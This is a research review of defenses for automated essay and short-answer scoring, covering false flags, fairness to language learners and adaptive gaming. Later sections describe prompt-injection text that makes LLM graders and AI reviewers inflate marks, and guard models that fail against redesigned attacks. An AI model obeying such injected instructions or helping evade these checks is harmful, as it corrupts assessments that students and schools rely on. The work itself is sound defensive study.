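More recent tests with new kinds of attack mostly concern other types of scorer. The defenses for short medical answers in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* carried over to new gaming strategies, but only artificial ones. In their work on search and reward models, Tamber and colleagues define failure as a ranking error, such as an irrelevant passage scoring above a relevant one after an attack. With a similar definition for essays, testers could try any new trick without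 first deciding what mark each spoiled essay deserves. They would only need to know that padding shouldn't raise the mark and that a BABEL essay shouldn't outscore an honest one.

### The same attack on a different question

Robustness may not even carry over from one question to another. Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, trained feature-based scorers like Ding and colleagues' on short answers in four languages. None of the scorers had a defense. These are the results for one physics question when the answers consisted of random words from general texts:

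| Training answers | Share with a human mark of 0 | Nonsense answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| English, school students (2,186) | 18% | 18% |
| English, random 300 of these | 17% | 0% |
| English, crowd workers | 38% | 71% |
| German | 40% | 88% |
| French | 33% | 93% |
| Spanish | 19% | 19% |

The three English scorers had the same design and faced the same nonsense, so the differences between them come from the training answers. Scorers trained on many answers marked zero rejected most of the nonsense, while those trained on few accepted most of it. When an answer contains nothing familiar from training, a scorer probably gives a default mark that depends on how common zeros were in training. If so, a high rejection rate doesn't always mean that the scorer can detect nonsense.

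The explanation can't be complete. On one chemistry question, the scorer trained on all 1,704 school answers rejected every one of these nonsense answers, while the scorer trained on a random 300 of those school answers rejected none. The share of zeros was almost the same in both training sets. On a second chemistry question, every scorer rejected at least 94% of the nonsense answers.

This is a problem for any testing company that checks a defense on a few questions and then uses it on new ones. A good average over the eight ASAP questions doesn't show how a defended scorer would treat gamed answers to a ninth. To find out, the company would need to leave both a kind of attack and a question out of training, then test the scorer on answers to that question that use that attack.

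## What the defenses cost honest writers

Most students aren't trying to fool the scorer, but a defense can still harm them by making everyone's marks slightly less accurate or by flagging an honest essay as gamed. False flags are rarer, but a student can lose the whole mark because of one.

### What a small loss of accuracy can hide

The joint system's QWK on honest essays is 0.015 lower than the plain scorer's. A few students may bear most of this loss, because the system gives a zero to every essay it flags. Farag and colleagues report that it wrongly flags 0.382% of the ASAP essays, or about 50.

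In the earlier example, a thousand honest essays were marked from 0 to 3, and QWK was 0.824. If a defense changes the machine's score from 3 to 0 on four essays that the human also gave a 3, the squared gaps add up to 336 instead of 300, the chance figure stays at 1,700, and QWK falls to 0.802. That drop is larger than the joint system's whole loss.

So the system's false flags could explain its lower QWK even if its other marks are as accurate as before. But without shared word vectors, the system flags 1% of honest essays, about 80 more than with them, and its QWK is only another 0.004 lower, which counts against this explanation. Perhaps the flagged essays deserved lower marks than those in the example, so flagging them reduced QWK less. Farag and colleagues don't report what marks the flagged essays deserved.

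Ding and colleagues found a more direct trade-off in short answers. Their feature-based scorer is very tolerant of bad spelling because it uses letter sequences as features. For example, it can match "bambboo" to "bamboo" because both contain "bam" and "amb". Removing the letter-sequence and single-word features blocks most of the nonsense, but a student who writes "bambboo" when asked what pandas eat may then get no credit.

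They plotted this trade-off for three changes to the scorer, and training on shuffled answers did best. Adding grammatical features wasn't worthwhile, since it raised the rejection rate by less than two percentage points and lowered QWK on real answers by more. But an average over all real answers doesn't show whether a loss of accuracy falls mainly on poor spellers, the group Ding and colleagues worry about.

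### How often a flag is right

Even a low false-flag rate can produce many false flags, because honest essays greatly outnumber gamed ones. If p is the share of essays that are gamed, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-flag rate, then

share of flags that are right = p × c / [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose that 500 of 100,000 essays are gamed and a detector catches 92% of them, or 460. The table shows what happens at the false-flag rates of five defenses:

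| Source of the false-flag rate | Rate | Honest essays flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS's BABEL advisory | 0.02% | about 20 | 96% |
| Joint system | 0.382% | 380 | 55% |
| Joint system without shared word vectors | 1% | 995 | 32% |
| Non-word filter for short answers | 3.6% | 3,580 | 11% |
| Unigram perplexity filter for short answers | over 50% | over 49,750 | under 1% |

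These figures are only an illustration, because the rates come from different systems and kinds of writing. The 92% is the recall for repetition, triggers, invented words and nonsense in Singla and colleagues' pilot study. The joint system probably catches only about 60% of shuffled essays. At that rate it would find 300 of the 500, and 44% of its flags would be correct.

The share of gamed essays is also a guess, and it affects the proportion of correct flags as much as the choice of detector does. If 5% of essays were gamed, 93% of flags would be correct at the joint system's false-flag rate and 57% at the non-word filter's rate. If 0.05% were gamed, those figures would fall to 11% and 1%.

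Published precision figures can therefore be very misleading. Singla and colleagues tested their trigger detector on essays of which half contained a trigger. If P is the precision in such a test and r the recall, the false-flag rate is

f = r × (1 − P) / P

Here are the results for the BERT scorer, recalculated for a test in which 0.5% of essays contain a trigger:

| Question | Precision in the test | False-flag rate | Precision at 0.5% |
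|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 3% |
| 6 | 90% | 11% | 4% |
| 8 | 96% | 4% | 11% |

On question 2, a detector with a precision of 84% in the laboratory would be wrong about 97% of the essays it flagged. (For question 8, the published accuracy implies a false-flag rate nearer 2%, which would raise the last figure to about 20%.)

Researchers can make the same mistake when they choose a threshold. Ding and colleagues set their non-word filter to maximise the average of the percentage of adversarial answers it rejects and the percentage of real answers it accepts. This gives a percentage point of each equal weight. With 500 gamed essays in 100,000, one point is 5 gamed essays or 995 honest ones. A testing company should therefore set a much stricter test for flagging an essay, unless it thinks missing one gamed essay is about 200 times as bad as flagging an honest one.

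### Which honest writers get flagged

Detectors wrongly flag some groups of students more often than others. The clearest measurements come from Louis and Higgins' off-topic detector, which wrongly flagged 9.7% of English learners' essays on short questions and 2.9% of those by applicants to graduate school. Correcting the essays' misspellings of words from the question cut the learners' rate to 5.4% and the applicants' to 2.5%, so misspellings probably explain much of the gap.

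Adding related words to the question further reduced false flags for both groups, but learners' essays were still about three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The two groups took different tests, and the learners' questions were slightly shorter, so some of the remaining difference may come from the questions. Relaxing the rule would reduce false flags but let more off-topic essays through. The detector misses 25% of off-topic essays if the assigned question only has to be one of the two most similar to the essay, rather than the most similar.

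ETS's BABEL advisory also flags English learners more often. According to Cahill and colleagues' figures, 88 of its 90 flags on real essays came from the English proficiency test, which supplied 65% of the essays. It flagged about one essay in 3,200 on that test, compared with one in 76,000 on the other tests. The difference did little harm, because nearly all of the flagged essays were very weak or non-scorable.

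A perplexity detector could wrongly flag language learners much more often than other writers, even if it flags few honest essays overall. The one that Singla and colleagues built flags about 1% of ordinary essays. Suppose that a tenth of the writers are learners, and that their essays' perplexity is on average one standard deviation higher than everyone else's. If perplexity is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off that flags 1% of all essays flags 5.6% of the learners' and 0.5% of everyone else's, so learners receive more than half of the false flags. The true difference could be larger or smaller, but an overall rate of 1% doesn't rule out one this large.

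Honest students also restate the question, which marking schemes often allow but which resembles gaming. Short answers are the most at risk of being mistaken for it. If a student restates a sixteen-word question and adds four words of her own, 80% of her answer is copied.

Texas gives an automatic zero to essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the passage, question or directions, though it doesn't apply this rule to its short-answer questions. The Texas Education Agency reports that its scoring engine gave zeros to about a tenth of the 3.2 million essays written in spring 2024, without any human reading them. Of all the essays, 4.7% got a zero for having eight words or fewer and 3.9% for copying. Most of the other zeros went to blank responses or refusals. Many of these zeros are surely correct, since an eight-word essay can show very little. But the rules affect young children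 most. The engine gave 9.6% of third-graders' essays a zero for length and 5.4% for copying, compared with 3.5% and 3.6% in the highest grade.

The joint system probably makes a different kind of mistake from a non-word filter. It can't flag an essay with a low predicted mark, so its false flags must fall on essays that the scorer rates fairly highly, such as a good essay with an unusual structure. Weak spellers are at less risk than they are with that filter, but a strong writer who is wrongly flagged can lose almost all of their marks.

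### What fairness studies measure

No published study appears to give false-flag rates by group for the joint system, for essay scorers trained on perturbed essays or for Singla and colleagues' detectors. Recent fairness research concentrates on the marks themselves:

- *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners* (2025) fine-tunes BERT scorers on science answers by learners, by other students and by mixtures of the two. It compares the scorers' accuracy and the gaps between the groups' average marks.
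- *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) finds no bias by gender, task or language on its main tests of French essays. Small biases by task and language appear among essays on which human raters agreed weakly. One of the severe errors it examines involves an essay with several misspellings, such as "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag).
- *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring* tests GPT on maths answers with features of African American Vernacular English. Small changes in the number of these features didn't affect the marks.

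These results are reassuring about scorers, but a detector that screens essays before scoring can still be unfair. In its evaluation, the Texas agency compares machine and human marks by gender, ethnicity, economic disadvantage and whether students are still learning English, but first removes answers that the engine or human raters flagged as unusual or unscorable. If the engine wrongly flagged English learners' essays twice as often as other students', this comparison wouldn't reveal it.

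Measuring rare errors also takes a lot of data. At the joint system's rate, a thousand honest essays by learners would produce about four false flags, too few to compare with another group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.4% and 0.8%, researchers would need nearly 6,000 honest essays from each group. The two groups together would be almost as large as the whole ASAP dataset, but a small fraction of what a testing company marks in a year.

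### An automatic zero or a human reading

The harm of a false flag depends mostly on whether the essay gets an automatic zero or a person reads it first.

Let G be the harm done when a gamed essay keeps its mark, and H the harm done to an honest writer by a flag. A detector does more good than harm if

p × c × G > (1 − p) × f × H

In the example with 500 gamed essays, the joint system's false-flag rate meets this condition only if H is less than about 1.2 times G. At the non-word filter's rate, H must be less than about an eighth of G. A student could lose a college place because of an undeserved zero, which is probably worse than the harm from one inflated mark, so neither rate is likely to justify automatic zeros. If a person reads the essay before the student gets a result, H may be only a short wait, which would make both rates acceptable.

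Checking the flagged essays by hand also takes relatively little time. At three minutes per essay, it would take 42 hours at the joint system's rate and about 200 at the non-word filter's, compared with 5,000 hours to read all 100,000 essays. A filter can therefore save 96% of the reading time even if nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

Texas sends some flagged answers to human raters, including those with many words that the engine didn't encounter in training. The agency says that the raters agreed very closely with the engine on these answers, and suggests that it might be able to stop sending them. They would then get automatic zeros if Texas treated them like the other flagged answers that no one reads. The close agreement is good evidence that few of them deserve any credit. But the engine may also not recognize misspelled words, so the few that do deserve credit probably include answers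 from students who spell poorly.

Human reading does more good before results come out than after. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that more than a third of the state exams the Dallas school district sent for human re-marking received higher scores. The district chose which exams to send, so a third isn't the machine's error rate, and nothing connects these errors to a detector. But the new scores arrived weeks after the school year ended, and in the meantime some students thought they had failed and might have to take a remedial class.

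A late correction also depends on somebody asking for one. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that families could request a new mark for $50. A student who gets an undeserved zero therefore needs an adult who suspects a mistake and can pay for a check. Children whose parents are still learning English may be the least likely to have such an adult.

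## Whether the defenses hold against writers who adapt

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defense by someone who has studied it or probed it by trial and error. Almost all tests of essay-scorer defenses have used attacks chosen without regard to the defense. These tests measure the share of those attacks that the defense stops, but a writer who knows about the defense can use an attack that wasn't tested.

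Let F(x) be the machine's mark for an essay x, q(x) the mark that careful human raters would give it, and g(x) a detector's suspicion score, with a person reading every essay above the threshold τ. A fixed test takes a set of bad essays and counts how many have a g(x) above τ. An adaptive writer needs only one essay:

maximise F(x) − q(x), subject to g(x) ≤ τ and x in X

Here X is the set of essays that the writer can produce. For a researcher with a copy of the scorer, X includes almost any string of words. For a student in an exam room, it includes only what she can compose or remember in half an hour, so a defense may work against the student even if it fails against the researcher.

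The two kinds of test can give very different results even for the same kind of attack. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, made at least 100 slightly altered versions of each text in a set and gave them to a classifier built on RoBERTa. The classifier labelled 90% of the altered versions correctly, but only 35.5% of the texts kept the right label in every version. An attacker who could try all the versions would therefore get a wrong label for nearly two texts in three.

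### Defenses that failed against designed attacks

Researchers in image recognition found earlier that detectors can fail when attackers adapt to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of altered images and defeated all of them. The first of their three attackers doesn't know there is a detector, the second knows its type but has no copy, and the third has full access to it. One detector, a network trained to recognise altered images of handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of the first attacker's images and none of the third's, which needed only about 10% more distortion. Singla and colleagues' trigger detector is also a network trained on examples of attacks, and its high accuracy was measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

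Defenses that change the classifier itself did little better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. They got past six completely and one partly. An exception was a version of adversarial training that keeps generating new attacks on the network as it trains. It performed as its developers had claimed, but the network still classified only 47% of attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to break a defense.

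By 2020, nearly all developers of such defenses ran their own adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated all thirteen defenses they examined, using simpler attacks than the developers had used. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

Defenses for language models have since failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses against attempts to make a model break its rules or follow an outsider's instructions. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including those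 where all the attacks prepared in advance had failed. The competition is the most relevant result for essays, because people who try things out and share what works are more like test takers than a search algorithm is.

These studies set a stricter standard than a testing company needs, since a company can tolerate a weakness that no student could find or use. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large amounts of computing power, and they test whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. But students can write whatever they like, which gives them more freedom than image attackers, who have to keep the altered image looking the same. The failures are therefore good evidence that published catch rates for essays overstate how often the defenses would catch informed attackers, but they don't show by how much.

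### Adaptive tests of programs that mark text

No one appears to have published a full adaptive evaluation of an essay-scorer defense. The pilot study by Singla and colleagues comes closest, but they don't mention showing the 23 participants how the detectors worked or which essays were flagged. The 92% recall on most of the participants' tricks was therefore probably measured on writers who weren't trying to avoid detection.

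There is more evidence on language models that grade from a marking scheme. These models can treat part of a student's answer as an instruction. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five such graders by adding text to answers to 30 questions, some of them essay questions. They assumed that a student sees only her marks and must use the same added text on every question. The added text raised the mark 57% of the time on average across the graders and three kinds of attack.

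One defense was a separate guard model that screens answers for such text. On a familiar kind of attack, two guard models had F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.97. On two less familiar kinds, the first model's scores fell to 0.93 and 0.86, and the second's to 0.11 and 0.06. Li and colleagues don't appear to have redesigned any attack to get past the guards, so even the higher scores may not hold against someone who does.

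They also found that an automated search guided only by marks did worse and less consistently than manually written text, because a mark doesn't show why an attempt failed. This is mildly reassuring for exams, where students rarely get more than a mark.

In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), researchers hid text in research papers to make an AI reviewer rate them more favourably. When the reviewer checked for such text before rating a paper, it detected 99% of the simple attacks. After the researchers redesigned the attack with this defense in mind, the reviewer detected 24%, and the average rating rose from 7.06 to 8.11. Older neural scorers don't follow instructions, so this attack wouldn't work on them, but detection rates measured on a fixed list of attacks may still overstate how well a defense works against writers who adapt.

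In a good adaptive test of an essay scorer, researchers would tell writers how the defense works, give them a set number of attempts and show them the mark after each one. Human raters would mark the same essays, and the researchers could report how far the machine's mark exceeds the human one after one, ten and a hundred attempts. A defense that fails only after fifty attempts could be acceptable for an exam that allows one, but not for a practice website with unlimited attempts.

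### What an informed writer would have to produce

Whether a defense makes gaming harder than learning to write better depends on what a writer who knows about it would have to produce instead:

| Defense | What it penalises | What could still pass | Is that better writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Good sentences in a bad order | Good sentences in a normal order | Yes, unless memorised |
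| Adversarial training | The kinds of damage used in training | Other kinds of damage | Usually not |
| Trigger detector | A few words with a large effect on the mark | Many words with a small effect each | Only if the words fit |
| Perplexity detector | Improbable text | Common phrases | Not if they are empty |
| Relevance check | Too little overlap with the question | The question's vocabulary | Partly |
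| Template detector | Known templates | New templates, or more original writing | Only the original writing |

A writer who knows how the joint system works can evade it with little effort. She loses nothing by keeping her sentences in order, since shuffling them would never have helped her. The system flags an essay when the gap between its predicted mark and its coherence score is large, but memorised vocabulary that raises the mark will often raise the coherence score too, leaving the gap too small to trigger a flag.

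Developers could make adversarial training harder to get around by searching for new trigger words throughout training. Essay researchers have mostly used fixed rules to spoil essays, whereas the form of adversarial training that withstood Athalye and colleagues' tests keeps searching for the network's current weaknesses. Developers would need to search for several kinds of attack, because Tamber and colleagues found that training text scorers against word substitutions doesn't reliably help against inserted passages. The strongest training Tamber and colleagues tested roughly tripled the number of steps needed to find successful attacks on reward models. The extra steps are a minor inconvenience for somebody with a copy of the scorer, but a large expense for somebody who has to pay for each test.

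The defenses are harder to pass in combination, because an essay must be orderly and fluent, use words that fit, stay near the topic and contain no known template. It may still argue poorly or get its facts wrong. A student who can compose such an essay during the exam has shown much of the ability that a language test measures. But most of the checks in the table can't detect whether she memorised it or had someone else write it, in which case it shows very little of that ability.

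### Memorised templates and shell language

*Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse* (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes language that states an argumentative essay's claims and evidence from language that organises them, such as "One serious weakness of this argument is". Students can memorise organising phrases like this one and use them with almost any question. Researchers call these memorised phrases shell language because they surround whatever the student has to add.

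Shell language makes an essay longer, and longer essays tend to get higher marks. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) ran a program that measures shell language on more than 200,000 GRE essays and checked its results against two scoring experts' judgments. They then had selected essays marked again and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original marks. The new marks were lower, but they attribute this to the original marking being lenient in general.

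This suggests that ETS's marking process wasn't easily fooled by shell language. But a human read every essay, so the study is weak evidence about a machine that marks alone. Human readers seem to notice when shell text lacks ideas. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style part four* quotes a report on GRE essays in which raters found shell text common in essays from China. They described three-paragraph responses that lacked ideas and had poor language. A scorer that weights length heavily could easily mark such an essay too high.

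Marking only the student's own words would be fairer than rejecting the whole essay. Wray and Pegg (2009), in *The effect of memorized learning on the writing scores of Chinese IELTS*, developed a procedure for separating text that probably reflects a candidate's own knowledge of English from text that probably doesn't. If only the first kind is marked, a template gains the student nothing, but a learner who has honestly memorised a few useful phrases keeps the marks for everything else. But a heavily templated essay may leave only thirty or forty words to judge.

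### How coaching firms learn what works

The best evidence of real adaptation comes from the Pearson Test of English. According to *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Pearson's template detector flagged fewer and fewer answers after its release. Each new version brought the rate back up, but it fell again each time.

A falling rate could be good or bad news. If u is the share of answers that rely on templates and c is the share of those that the detector catches, then

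share of answers flagged = u × c (ignoring false flags)

A drop in the detection rate could mean either that fewer test takers use templates or that the detector misses more of them. Pearson's staff suspected that test takers had switched to new templates, and recent answers and social media posts confirmed it. The rate's recovery after each update also suggests this, since adding templates to the detector's list wouldn't catch many more people if most had stopped using them. Pearson redacts the rates and dates, so it's impossible to tell whether a new template stays useful for weeks or months.

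The detector changed what coaches teach. In online videos, they increasingly tell students that a template alone won't get a high mark. They advise students to address the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and make sure the added text is correct. This is the clearest case of a defense pushing people towards better writing, even though the detector never caught every template.

Coaches respond to other changes too. The coaching firm E2Language, in its guide *PTE Academic*, tells students that a person now also marks the content of their essays and that generic templates may lower their scores. Test companies' publications help coaches follow these changes. TOEFL Resources' *More on templates and human raters* repeats Pearson's explanation that its system rates the evidence of gaming in each answer from 0 to 1.

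A coaching firm can also run something like an experiment. Suppose a trick raises the mark by half a point, and marks vary between similar students with a standard deviation of 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the firm would need about 31 students who use the trick and 31 who don't. Unlike a single student, a large firm could manage that in a few weeks. To detect a gain of a quarter of a point, it would need about 123 students in each group.

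Automatic zeros make the firm's job much easier. If a detector gives a zero to 58% of the answers that use a certain template, the chance that at least one of five students gets a zero is 1 − 0.42⁵, or about 99%. A detector that works from a list will probably catch either nearly all the answers with that template or very few, so two or three results may be enough. A small deduction for suspicious text would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in marks, but an honest student would also find it harder to notice and challenge.

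Firms can also try to hide templates from the testing company. TOEFL Resources, in *On topic templates other delights*, suggests that Pearson relies mainly on templates it finds online, and asks what happens to those that are never posted there. One answer is to compare students' essays with each other. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoESD*, describe an ETS system that finds copied texts this way and has people review the results. It should be able to find a private template if at least two students use it.

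A firm could make this less likely by giving its students different templates. If 20 students each get one at random from a stock of 200, a given student has about a 9% chance of sharing hers with another. Writing 200 good templates used to be a lot of work, but a language model can now do most of it.

### Essays that a language model wrote

In an early example of this problem, Ding and colleagues (2020) used GPT-2 to imitate a student who searches the web and pastes random sentences into an answer. One answer included the statement that "the panda has to eat bamboo to be able to consume bamboo". A scorer could still have rejected these grammatical answers for their content, but current models usually get the content right as well.

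Most of the other defenses have nothing to detect in a fluent, orderly essay on the right topic. The joint system will probably give the essay a high mark and a high coherence score, and the essay's perplexity will be low. A perplexity detector with a minimum cut-off might flag some of these essays as too predictable, but it would also flag students who write in plain, conventional English.

If human raters would give the essay the same mark, F(x) − q(x) is zero and the scorer has scored the text correctly. The mark is wrong only because the student didn't write the essay. A human rater who sees only the essay can make the same error, so the company needs evidence about who wrote it.

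ETS reports that detectors of AI-written text can identify essays from a range of language models with high accuracy, but that developers will have to keep updating the detectors as new models appear. The same cycle occurs with templates, but here AI companies drive part of it by releasing new models.

High accuracy on unedited AI-written essays is weak evidence that a detector will catch students who try to avoid it. A student can mix the model's sentences with her own or rewrite them, and a student who has memorised an AI-written template will reproduce it with her own mistakes. The more a student changes the text, the more of the writing is hers, so there is no clear point at which the essay stops being gamed.

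Coaches can also practise on language models. Testing companies don't usually release their scorers, but anyone can give a public model a marking scheme and have it mark thousands of drafts. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach for an attacker who has no copy of the detector and so trains a substitute, hoping that attacks that fool the substitute will also fool the detector. Practising this way should work best against a scorer built on a model similar to the public one. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) adds that the public knows far more about the weaknesses of language models than it did about those of earlier scorers.

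### How test conditions limit adaptation

Test conditions can limit what a writer can produce, whatever defense the scorer has. In a supervised room without phones or internet access, a student can't query a language model, though she can memorise text that one wrote for her beforehand. In a test taken at home, she could query one on a hidden second device, so the testing company depends much more on supervision and on detecting AI-written text.

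Changing the questions makes memorised essays less useful. A student who memorises ten essays for a test with 200 possible questions has a 5% chance of getting a question that one of them answers. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses* explains that large pools of questions made this strategy impractical, so test takers turned to templates, which fit many questions. Students still memorise the templates, but they at least have to fill the gaps themselves.

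Limiting attempts works well against a student experimenting alone but does little against a coaching firm, which can learn the same thing from 62 students with one attempt each. To slow a firm down, the testing company could release results later or report marks in larger steps, but either change would make the results less useful to honest students.

Human audits can reveal an attack that the software misses if the company chooses the right essays to check. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* recommends measuring the machine's confidence and relying on human marking when its marks are less trustworthy. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a scorer may also assign high confidence to its mark for a well-made template. The company therefore also needs to read a random sample of the essays that passed every check.

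The sample doesn't have to be large. Suppose that templates make up 5% of unflagged essays just after an update and 10% a few months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the company would need about 435 essays from each period, or about 22 hours of reading per period at three minutes per essay. It would need more essays in practice, because raters often disagree about what counts as a template.

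How quickly the company acts on the audit matters as much as what the audit finds. A template helps a student only if it is still undetected when she takes the test. If she needs a month to memorise it and the company updates its detector every two weeks, she can't know when she starts whether it will still work.
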